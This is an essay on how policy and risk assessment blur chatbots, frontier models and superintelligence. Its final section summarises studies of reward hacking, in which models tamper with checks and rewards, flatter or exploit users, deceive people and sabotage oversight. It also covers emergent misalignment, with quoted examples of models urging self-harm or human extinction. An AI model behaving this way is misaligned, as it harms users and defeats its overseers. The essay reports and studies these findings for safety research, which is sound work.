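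Only the EU and South Korea use a compute threshold in their definitions. Korea sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and also requires that the model be state of the art and meet a test of severity. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is at five times the EU threshold and half the Korean one, so the EU presumes that it carries systemic risk, while Korea excludes it from the class. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could be in the Korean class when it is new and drop out once better models appear, even though its weights and dangers have not changed.

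The survey's prohibitions address what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Only eleven of the provisions on assessing systemic risk mention loss of control. The assessment framework for government agencies in New South Wales, Australia, includes one of the most specific questions about it: whether a system can be shut down without resistance. An agency that buys a chatbot therefore has to answer a question that most writers associate with superintelligence.

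The survey is a draft. Schwab and colleagues based their framework partly on the AI Act, which they acknowledge partly explains the EU's strong result. They also used AI models for much of the extraction. In the abstract, they write that only the EU has a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but in the findings they list Article 30 of Korea's act as another. These weaknesses don't affect the comparison of the two compute thresholds, which comes from the legal texts.

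### The June order on covered frontier models

The United States has no general federal law on frontier models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on AI and cybersecurity that created the category "covered frontier model". The order told agencies to define the category by developing a classified test of cyber capabilities and setting the level at which a model qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether each model qualifies.

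This category is narrower than California's in that it excludes a model with alarming knowledge of biological viruses but ordinary hacking skills, however much compute its training took. It may also be broader, since it could include a small model that is excellent at breaking into computers. The test measures ability directly, which avoids Newsom's objection to compute limits, but the threshold is classified, so outsiders can't check it or tell which models exceed it.

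Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any mandatory licence. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government has therefore been willing to use compulsion too, though not through this scheme.

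### Artificial intelligence becomes "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September Trump signed another order, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Under the order, which Hindustan Times printed in full, agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. It also states that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. Agencies don't have to change earlier regulations, contracts or grants.

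The executive order's term "Super Intelligence" applies to exactly the technologies that a 2021 law on AI research defines as artificial intelligence. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, that law covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This definition includes GPT-6 Astra, spam filters and programs that suggest films.

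The order justifies the name by citing the abilities of "today's frontier systems", which it says go far beyond imitating parts of human intelligence. This could be a reason to rename frontier models, but the order gives no reason to rename spam filters.

The order may eventually produce a different definition. It gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose one for Congress that reflects the abilities of frontier systems. No proposal seems to be public so far, but Kratsios may have met the deadline without publishing one. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order does not say whether the text will be published.

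Only Congress can change the statutory definition, and the law firm notes that broadening or narrowing it could change which products existing laws cover. A definition limited to frontier systems would again distinguish them from spam filters. It would also leave agencies without a term for spam filters, unless the White House allowed them to use "AI" again. If this definition replaced the old one, laws that rely on the statutory definition could stop applying to much ordinary software.

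The order imposes nothing on private companies, though Trump has suggested that requirements will follow. On 8 October he wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but he named no penalty. In November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, would soon make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that neither the SEC nor the White House immediately gave details. The SEC could question companies about the wording of their filings, but a binding requirement would probably need a formal rule with a cost-benefit analysis. Companies could then challenge the rule in court as compelled speech.

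### The reasons for the name and the critics' reply

The administration mainly argues that the old name undersells the technology. Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The White House claims in a fact sheet that the new name conveys the technology's "true capabilities", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

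News reports add a motive that the order doesn't mention. Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve public opinion, and cites a poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. The Straits Times also presents the change as an effort to repair the technology's reputation.

Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, notes that the administration took a term that experts already used for something else. Bello explains that superintelligence, in the established sense, is a threshold no system has reached. If every AI system already has that name, the word can't mark a line above which governments would check systems more closely.

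A speech by Kratsios shows the ambiguity. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", as quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. In the older sense of the word, this would reject international control only of machines that greatly exceed human ability, while in the administration's sense it rejects international control of AI in general. The broader policy includes the narrower one, but someone might well oppose a global regulator for chatbots and want one for superintelligence in the older sense.

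The reverse confusion is also possible. If Congress banned building superintelligence until scientists could show that it was safe, an agency that applied the executive branch's definition to the ban would have to stop people from building spam filters. Courts would be unlikely to read the law that way, since legislators would surely include their own definition. But the agency's public guidance would then use two nearly identical words for very different things.

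Bello's objection is therefore stronger for public debate than for law, because a statute can set a threshold without a special name. SB 53 uses the term "frontier model" and a numerical cutoff, and Trump's June order uses "covered frontier model" and a classified test. Twenty-nine countries and the European Commission have backed a Finnish and Norwegian call for an institution that would bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed", also without needing the word "superintelligence". The renaming does make it harder for a voter or journalist to ask a short question, such as whether the government has a plan for superintelligence. Under the new name, an official can truthfully answer by describing a plan for passport renewals, because the government's new America.gov portal runs on chatbots.

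Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, is more critical of the old vocabulary. Sinha thinks both the hype and the warnings about superintelligent machines distract regulators from how the software works. The computer scientist John McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to set his project apart from cybernetics, a rival field. The name was a kind of branding, which is a good reason not to treat it as neutral. But widening a word that had a fairly specific meaning could still do harm.

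Foreign governments have only partly adopted the new name. After the US government pressed its partners to use it, the chair of the International Monetary Fund's steering committee used "advanced intelligence technologies" in an October statement instead of the old name or the new one.

At home, the administration also uses the new term for narrower matters. On the day of the order, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It concerns internal controls and audits for models that might help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord therefore covers foundation models, while the order's definition covers nearly all AI. Neither singles out systems that exceed people in every area.

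### One company's three documents

OpenAI sells a chatbot, trains frontier models and says it is working towards superintelligence, and it has written separate rules or proposals for each.

| Document | What it covers | Harm in view | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usage policies** (October 2025 version) | What people do with OpenAI's products | From bad medical advice to weapons | Users and the firms that build on OpenAI's models |
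| **Preparedness Framework** (April 2025 version) | Abilities of its most capable models in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | OpenAI |
| ***Governance of superintelligence*** (2023) and the November 2026 statement | Future systems far beyond human ability | Loss of control, up to extinction | The industry and governments |

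OpenAI's usage policies mostly regulate what people do with its products. They forbid using the products to promote suicide or to give individual medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. A sixteen-year-old who tells ChatGPT that he wants to die does not violate these rules. How the chatbot should answer him depends on the model's training and the product's design, which OpenAI covers in other documents.

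OpenAI's framework sets a far higher threshold for severe harm than California's SB 53. An accident that killed 200 people would exceed SB 53's threshold of 50 but fall short of the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition. The framework also covered persuasion until April 2025, when OpenAI removed it and said it would handle that risk through its usage policies and its rules for how models behave. This moved persuasion from the rules for models to the rules for products. The change makes sense for users who want to run deceptive political campaigns, but less sense for a model that persuades people without being asked to, because in that case there is no user for a usage policy to restrict.

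In the 2023 essay *Governance of superintelligence*, Sam Altman and two colleagues proposed an international authority, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, to inspect the most advanced projects. They wanted companies and open-source developers to remain free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without such regulation, and thought the risks of the systems of the time were comparable to those of other internet technologies. OpenAI thus clearly separated superintelligence from existing models, but the essay gave no figure for the threshold between them, and OpenAI's November 2026 statement still sets no initial limit.

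The frontier framework's category for AI self-improvement is its closest link to the superintelligence statements. A model reaches the "Critical" level in this category if it can fully automate AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had adequate safeguards, though it can also change the threshold.

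In April 2026, Anthropic conceded that a new Claude model met its threshold for biological and chemical weapons under "a very literal reading", though it thought the model did not pose the danger the threshold was meant to capture. It rewrote the threshold a month later. Bello quotes the French non-profit CeSIA as saying that a safety floor that each laboratory can move on its own "isn't a floor". The old wording may have been poor, but a company that both writes the threshold and judges whether its product has crossed it will have trouble convincing outsiders of that.

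### Cases that fall between the categories

The attack on Hugging Face involved no consumer product, so rules for chatbots don't apply. The models were frontier models, which SB 53 covers, but the law requires companies to report only certain incidents, mostly ones that cause deaths, injuries or a catastrophe as the law defines it. As far as anyone has reported, the attack caused none of these. A company might still have to report it if the agents had deceived their developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, though lawyers could dispute whether they did. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report a near miss in the twenty jurisdictions they studied.

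In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute described nineteen similar cases, in ten test runs, in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. The institute can publish its findings but has no legal power to make a developer change a model.

Models that a company uses only internally are another difficult case. China's first draft of its 2023 rules on generative AI covered unreleased systems, but the final version exempted them. The AI Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the market, though its preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant rules. SB 53 covers internal use more clearly, requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. But the state doesn't get to examine the models.

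Small specialised models can fall outside all three categories. A model that designs viruses isn't a chatbot, takes far fewer than 10^26 operations to train and, like a chess program, is too narrow to be a superintelligence. The European Commission could designate such a model as a systemic risk despite its size, but only if it counted as general-purpose, which is doubtful for a model that works only with genomes. In the United States, the June order wouldn't cover it either, because the classified test is about hacking.

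Emotional dependence can affect many people even when a model has no dangerous capabilities. OpenAI estimates that it affects over a million ChatGPT users a week. SB 243 doesn't limit how attached an adult may become to a chatbot. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't track dependence, and its usage policies don't prohibit talking to ChatGPT for six hours a night.

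## How a risk assessment changes when the three are treated as one

In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, most of them without obvious harm. Both facts can be true because they concern different systems. An assessor who calls them all "AI" can reach a false conclusion from true premises, by citing the survey to show that AI is dangerous or the harmless chats to show that it is safe.

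### When "AI" changes its meaning halfway

A common argument for the safety of AI has three lines:

1. Hundreds of millions of people use AI, and there has been no disaster.
2. A technology that so many people use without disaster is safe.
3. Therefore, AI is safe.

In line 1, "AI" means chatbots and similar products, since those are what people use. If line 3 is about the same products, the argument is reasonable, although "no disaster" leaves out the deaths in the lawsuits against OpenAI. But people often apply line 3 to the next frontier model or even superintelligence. Neither premise is about those, so the step to line 3 is faulty when "AI" takes on this wider meaning.

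The reverse argument is that AI could end humanity, this chatbot is AI, and so this chatbot could end humanity. But the first premise is about a system that somebody might build one day, not this chatbot. Similarly, "mushrooms can kill you" is true because a few wild species are deadly, but that is no reason to avoid mushroom soup in a restaurant.

An assessor can catch this error by replacing "AI" in each line with a more specific term. "Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots without disaster, so superintelligence is safe" is obviously a bad argument. The replacement also makes the missing premise clear enough to debate: that a superintelligence would behave much as chatbots do. Someone might also object to a chatbot because subscriptions help pay for the development of superintelligence. That may be a reason not to subscribe, but it is no reason to expect the chatbot to hurt the subscriber.

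The meaning of "safe" can also shift. "Claude 5.1 is safe" could be true of Fable 5.1, the version the public can buy, but false of the same weights if they were stolen.

A new label may also affect how people use a chatbot, even though it doesn't change how many mistakes the chatbot makes. After the US government renamed AI "Super Intelligence", Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk adopted the term on their companies' earnings calls, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept "AI". Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* warns that the word suggests a chatbot knows better than its user, who may then check its answers less carefully. The article has no data on this, but it is plausible.

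### Harmless chats and the rule of three

An assessor who keeps the terms straight can still apply evidence to a case it doesn't cover. Statisticians have a quick rule for how much a clean record proves. Suppose that each use of a system causes harm with an unknown probability p, and that n independent uses have caused none. The probability of such a record is

(1 − p)^n

If p were so high that this probability fell below 5 per cent, the clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. The highest p that is still compatible with the record, at 95 per cent confidence, is therefore the one that makes the expression equal to 0.05. For small p,

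(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if pharmacists check 3,000 randomly chosen answers about drug doses and find none that is dangerous, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such answers are dangerous. The rule suits this case because the sample comes from the answers they want to know about. But if people ask the chatbot a million questions about doses every week, it could still be giving nearly 1,000 dangerous answers a week.

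Suppose a chatbot has had a billion chats without any known harm. The rule of three puts the rate of harm below about 3 in a billion, but only if the company would have learned of any harm. If it learns of only one harmful chat in a hundred, the limit is a hundred times higher, and the billion chats could include about 300 harmful ones.

The chats must also be independent of one another, and whether they are depends on the assessor's question. If she is asking whether ordinary training ever produces a model with harmful goals, a billion chats with one model count as a single case, because the model either has such goals or doesn't. With twenty well-behaved models, the upper limit on how often training produces a harmful one is about 3/20, or 15 per cent. Even this limit is too low, because developers train their models in similar ways and a model that hid its harmful goals would count as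 well-behaved.

The most serious problem is that the people in the sample may be unlike the people who pose the danger. If 1,000 of the billion chats came from people seriously trying to get help with a weapon, the limit for those chats is 3 in 1,000, a million times higher than the limit for all chats. If no such person has tried yet, the rule gives no limit.

Attackers also don't choose their prompts at random. Suppose that one prompt in ten trillion gets past the safeguards. The chance that a billion random chats include such a prompt is 1 in 10,000. But an attacker can search for one, perhaps by adapting prompts that nearly worked, and then reuse it until the developer closes the gap. A billion ordinary chats without a failure are therefore weak evidence that the safeguards will stop an attacker.

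There are also no observations of a future system that could evade human supervision. Findings about what causes a model's behavior, such as the effect of training on users' approval, may still apply to it, but another billion harmless chats would add nothing to those findings.

People make the same mistake in the other direction. Liao and colleagues simulated crisis conversations, and about a sixth of GPT-5.5's went badly. This doesn't show that a sixth of all ChatGPT conversations go badly, because every simulated user was thinking about suicide.

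### Three risks in one score

Governments and companies like to summarise risks in a single score because they have to divide one budget among those risks. They usually multiply the probability of each harm by its size and add the results. The table shows this multiplication for three risks over one year. All the numbers are invented, and the unit of harm is one week of healthy life lost by one person.

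| | Frequent small harm | Rare large harm | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | Users become dependent on a chatbot | Someone uses a foundation model in a biological attack | People lose control of a superintelligence |
| **Probability** | 1% for each of 100 million users | 1 in 1,000 | Unknown, from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 |
| **Harm if it happens** | 1 week per affected user | 1 billion weeks (about 500,000 deaths) | 10 trillion weeks (most people alive die) |
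| **Expected harm** | 1 million weeks | 1 million weeks | 1 million to 100 billion weeks |
| **Possible remedy** | Redesign the product | Protect the weights, screen requests, prepare hospitals | Don't build it until control is demonstrated |

Dependence and the attack would get the same score because their expected harm is the same. Over ten years, users would lose about 10 million weeks to dependence, and researchers could measure whether a redesign helped. The attack, by contrast, would most likely not happen, since the chance of ten years without one is 0.999^10, or about 99 per cent. An official who judged by the record would then conclude that the safeguards against an attack were a waste of money. Redesigning the chatbot would not prevent an attack, and better security for the model's weights would not help a dependent user.

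The unknown probability causes a different problem. If loss of control is at the bottom of its range, the total for all three risks is 3 million weeks, and a redesign that halves dependence lowers it by a sixth. At the top of the range, the same redesign lowers the total by about 0.0005 per cent. If an assessor used the middle of the range instead, the total would mostly reflect which average she picked. The ordinary average of the two ends is about 50 billion weeks, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 316 million, less than a hundredth of that.

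Expected harm is still a reasonable way to compare risks whose probabilities are fairly well known, such as two faults in the same app. Publishing the total without its parts is a mistake, because the choice of remedy depends on the parts.

A study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative avoided part of this error. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk separately, and judged 18 of them more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. When asked to assume cost-effective countermeasures, the experts lowered every estimate, but five stayed above 10 per cent. Those five, which a single score for "AI risk" would not have identified, included weapons and cyberattacks, as well as inequality and unemployment.

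But the study's definition of a catastrophe combines very different outcomes: more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A 10 per cent chance of losing $100 billion and a 10 per cent chance of losing a million lives would look the same in the results, though a government would presumably spend far more to prevent the deaths. The AI Impacts question has a milder version of this problem because it combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, which some people would survive.

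### Age checks against weight theft

Merging the risks also makes it easy to choose a remedy for the wrong one. Someone might reason that AI is dangerous, that a certain measure makes AI safer, and that the measure therefore reduces the danger. Even if the first two claims are true, the measure may reduce a different danger from the one that prompted it.

An age check on a chat app can keep a fourteen-year-old away from a sexual role-play character, and encryption might stop someone who breaks into the developer's servers from stealing the model's weights. Neither measure reduces the other risk, because the thief doesn't go through the sign-up page and encrypting the weights doesn't change which characters a child can talk to.

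Compute limits are a poor remedy for emotional dependence. California's threshold for frontier models is 10^26 operations, about 300 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, so a companion app could use a very fluent model trained with far less compute than that. ELIZA, the 1960s program, needed no training compute. A developer can also give a small model the features that seem to foster dependence, such as constant availability.

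An assessor can check whether a remedy fits a harm by listing the steps that lead to the harm and asking which ones the remedy would interrupt. For weight theft, someone has to get into the network, copy the files, find enough computing power and run the model, and an age check would interrupt none of these steps.

The steps are a better guide than the three categories because the same remedy sometimes works in more than one category. Checking who a user is can keep children out of a companion app, and Anthropic also uses such checks to decide which organisations may use Mythos 5.1.

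Some remedies for one problem make another worse. Deleting conversations quickly protects people who have told a chatbot about their depression, but it also destroys the records an analyst would need to find an account that has requested hundreds of phishing emails. Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers look for the causes of flattery, but anyone else can then remove the safeguards. An assessment that records only whether a measure is "good for AI safety" omits these trade-offs.

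### How researchers and policymakers define AI

These errors would be rarer if everyone who wrote about AI had the same systems in mind. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, measured how much definitions of AI differed. In 2019 they surveyed 98 AI researchers and then another 86, and analysed 40 English-language policy documents by governments, non-profits and companies. They sorted the definitions using a standard textbook's scheme, which separates those that compare machines to people from those that describe an ideal, such as achieving a specified goal.

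In the larger survey, only 18 researchers wrote their own definition, and 72 per cent of these definitions described an ideal. In the other survey, the researchers chose among four ready-made definitions, and 65 per cent preferred one that described an ideal. In the policy documents, 57 per cent of the definitions compared AI to human thought or behaviour. To check their own judgement, Krafft and colleagues also counted the definitions that contained the word "human" and found it in 28 per cent of the researchers' definitions and 62 per cent of the documents' definitions. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

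The definition of AI can determine what an assessor looks at. In the survey, 80 per cent of the researchers agreed that automated licence plate readers are AI, but city employees in earlier work by members of the same team had not counted them. If those employees listed their city's AI risks, they would leave out a system that can track where people drive.

Krafft and colleagues suspect that defining AI by comparison with humans leads policymakers to worry too much about future machines and too little about existing ones. Their data don't show this, because they measured definitions and not what anyone did with them. The link is also doubtful because such definitions can cover existing machines. One of their examples, from the Alan Turing Institute, defines AI as making computers do things that require intelligence when people do them, which would include reading a licence plate.

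Other causes may explain part of the gap between researchers and documents. The researchers answered for themselves, while organisations usually write policy documents for the general public, and comparing AI with people is an easy way to explain it. Some of the documents also came from companies such as Microsoft, so together they only roughly represent lawmakers' views. The study also predates ChatGPT, so a definition that described hypothetical machines in 2019 may fit a product that people use today.

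### Every task or every occupation

The AI Impacts surveys come closer to an experiment, since they contain two questions that ought to have nearly the same answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. Some forecast when unaided machines could do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers, and others forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

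An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or come very close. But the combined forecast from 2023 gave machines a 50 per cent chance of being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation only by 2116. An official planning that year would have had 24 years to prepare based on the first date and 93 based on the second. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. In the December 2024 round, which had 1,580 respondents, the dates were 2042 and 2098, as Portfolio reports.

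Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the researchers asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a specific job, such as a surgeon's, may make full automation seem further away than the abstract phrase "every task" does.

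Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some respondents may have associated occupations, but not tasks, with physical work, or may have forecast when employers would use the machines, although they were told not to. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may have expected a few jobs, such as priest, to remain with people, or may not have thought about the questions carefully. Respondents were told to ignore any advantage of being human, so making an exception for priests would also be a sign of careless reading.

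The format of a question can change a forecast even when the definition stays the same. For "every task", half of the survey's respondents estimated the probability for given years, and the other half estimated the year for given probabilities. The forecast was 34 years away in one format and 17 in the other. Grace and colleagues combined both formats for tasks and for occupations, so this difference doesn't explain the gap between those two forecasts.

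How the answers are combined also matters. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* says that using medians instead of means changes the numbers a lot, but reports very low confidence that medians are better. It also favours merging the tasks and occupations questions into one forecast. That would make the headline forecast more balanced, but it would hide how heavily the researchers' answers depended on the wording.

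Who answers a survey can matter more than any of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which included a question about extinction or severe disempowerment adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, while the researchers' median in 2023 was 5 per cent. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but people who choose to attend an event on existential risk are probably more worried about it than most.

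AI researchers can also seem much less worried when they are asked a different question. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 of them in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and still worry more about deepfakes day to day.

### Five dates for human-level AI

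Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, and they rely on different definitions of AGI. For its question about "weakly general AI", the forecasting site Metaculus requires a single system to pass a short list of tests, including a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. Its question about the "first general AI system" has harder tests and also requires the system to assemble a model car using a robot.

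The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a much more demanding definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

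| Event | Forecasters | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" | Metaculus users, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| "First general AI system" | Metaculus users, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Machines can do every task | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| AGI, as the panel defines it | Experts, April and May 2026 | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Machines can do every occupation | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

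The two Metaculus dates are the easiest to compare because they come from the same site on the same day. The question with harder tests has a date four years later. Definitions explain less of the difference between dates from different groups. "Every task" includes physical work such as wiring a house, so it should be harder to reach than the panel's AGI, which excludes such work. Yet the researchers' date is eight years earlier, even though they answered more than a year before the panel, when models were weaker. Either the groups have different expectations of AI or the questions lead people to think about it differently. The panel's superforecasters gave 2047 and the experts gave 2050 for the same definition, so that three-year difference comes from who answered.

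The panel's date is also conditional. The median expert thought there was an 80 per cent chance that AGI would come before 2100, and 2050 is the median year if it does. For an overall chance of 50 per cent, the conditional chance has to reach

0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5 per cent

The experts' conditional forecast was 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so this would happen around 2057. That date is approximate because it combines medians from different people's answers, but a newspaper that wrote "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be giving a date about seven years too early.

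The experts forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, not when it would arrive. An expert who believed that AGI would arrive in 2035, but that most of the panel wouldn't admit it until 2045, would have to answer 2045. Under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, a commenter thanks the institute for revising that text and an earlier report after critics pointed out an error of this sort. A footnote in the 2026 results still describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

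The best way to isolate the effect of a definition is to ask the same people about both terms. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews did this with 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3 per cent of respondents (about 23 people) thought it already existed. Only 5.9 per cent (about 6 people) thought the same of superintelligence, defined as a system that considerably exceeds the best human experts across a wide range of fields. These numbers are small, and the sample may not represent the field, but a reporter who treated the two terms as synonyms could use either percentage under the same headline.

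## What is lost when the three are kept apart

People who keep chatbots, foundation models and superintelligence apart avoid many errors, but they can miss what the three have in common. For example, one team at a company might work on flattery in the chat app while another tests models for dangerous abilities and a third studies superintelligence. The teams may not notice that the same training method causes problems in all three areas.

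### Flattery and cheating as one fault

The rewards used in training can measure the wrong thing. Rewarding users' approval made GPT-4o flatter people, and an agent trained to write code that passes automatic checks can earn its reward by tampering with the checks. Researchers call both reward hacking. If they are the same fault, studying flattery could teach developers something about deception in agents, and perhaps about a superintelligence that nobody can study yet.

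In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested what happens when language models are rewarded for users' approval. They trained 11 fairly small models in three simulated settings, with another model estimating how satisfied each user would be with an answer. Half of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning they preferred answers that pleased them immediately, even if the advice would hurt them later. In one example, an aspiring fashion model asked about smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot replied "you'd be a fool not to try". A cautious new parent who asked about smoking to relieve stress got sensible advice on other ways to relax.

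Nobody had told the models to harm anyone, and harmless answers could also earn high ratings. Larger models exploited gameable users less when the chatbot acted as a life coach (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when it acted as a general assistant (+0.81). Most safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would exploit users, but sycophancy scores did in the general-assistant setting. This is some evidence that a test designed for chatbots can reveal a wider weakness, though it comes from only 11 models and simulated users.

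*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) describes a more direct link between flattery and cheating. In an experiment by Denison and colleagues, models trained in settings they could game went from sycophancy to worse forms of gaming. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, these included tampering with the reward itself, which standard safety training didn't prevent. The researchers built the settings to be easy to game, so the experiment shows that flattery can lead to tampering but not how often it does in ordinary training.

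### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on how misbehaviour spreads. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of about 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves and arguing for wiping out humanity. A comparison model trained on secure code didn't do this. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

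The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the often-quoted rate of 20 per cent comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with other kinds of bad training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. This is more surprising, because a reward is only a number and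 contains no example of how to misbehave.

Wang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. A plausible explanation is that training on bad advice teaches a model to act like the sort of character who would give it. But in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) list several competing explanations and consider the question open because researchers have tested each one on different models and data.

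Two studies came closer to how companies train agents. When OpenAI's researchers let a model cheat on real coding tasks, it did not become broadly misaligned, but it did deceive people and sabotage oversight more. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the kind of training environments it uses for its products. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved elsewhere, including by sabotage. Eshuijs and colleagues report that the misbehavior appeared in both safety evaluations and realistic agent tasks, and that more varied safety training was among the remedies that worked. They also note that Anthropic disclosed few details of the training, so other researchers can't easily reproduce the result or find out why the misbehavior was broader than in OpenAI's study.

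Schreiber and Goldstein's replication makes the effect of insecure code look less general. They found it again in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. The effect also tended to appear late in training, after the model had mostly learned the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

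"Misalignment" may also be too broad a word for what these models have in common. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including sycophancy, deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed a lot in which behaviours had become more common. A flattering chatbot and an agent that sabotages tests could therefore have similar overall rates but different problems.

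### What the experiments show about superintelligence

These experiments support one premise of the argument for catastrophe, that training can produce behaviour the developers neither wanted nor expected. They provide much less evidence about the other premises. None of the models could resist correction. Wang and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, then completely suppressed its misalignment with about 200 harmless examples. The argument for catastrophe is about a system that would prevent its developers from correcting it in this way.

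Most of the misbehaviour was also unlike what MIRI worries about, which is a system with a lasting goal that it hides. When a chatbot praises the extinction of humanity, anyone who reads the answer can see that something is wrong. The increase in deception and sabotage after reward hacking is more relevant, though it doesn't show that a model had such a goal.

Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and misalignment, but this does not establish that the problem will get worse as models grow. The correlation rests on 13 models, one of which, GPT-4o, has a size that outsiders can only estimate. Eshuijs and colleagues also found that the effect of size can reverse from one setting to another. Neither study is a good basis for a forecast about superintelligence.

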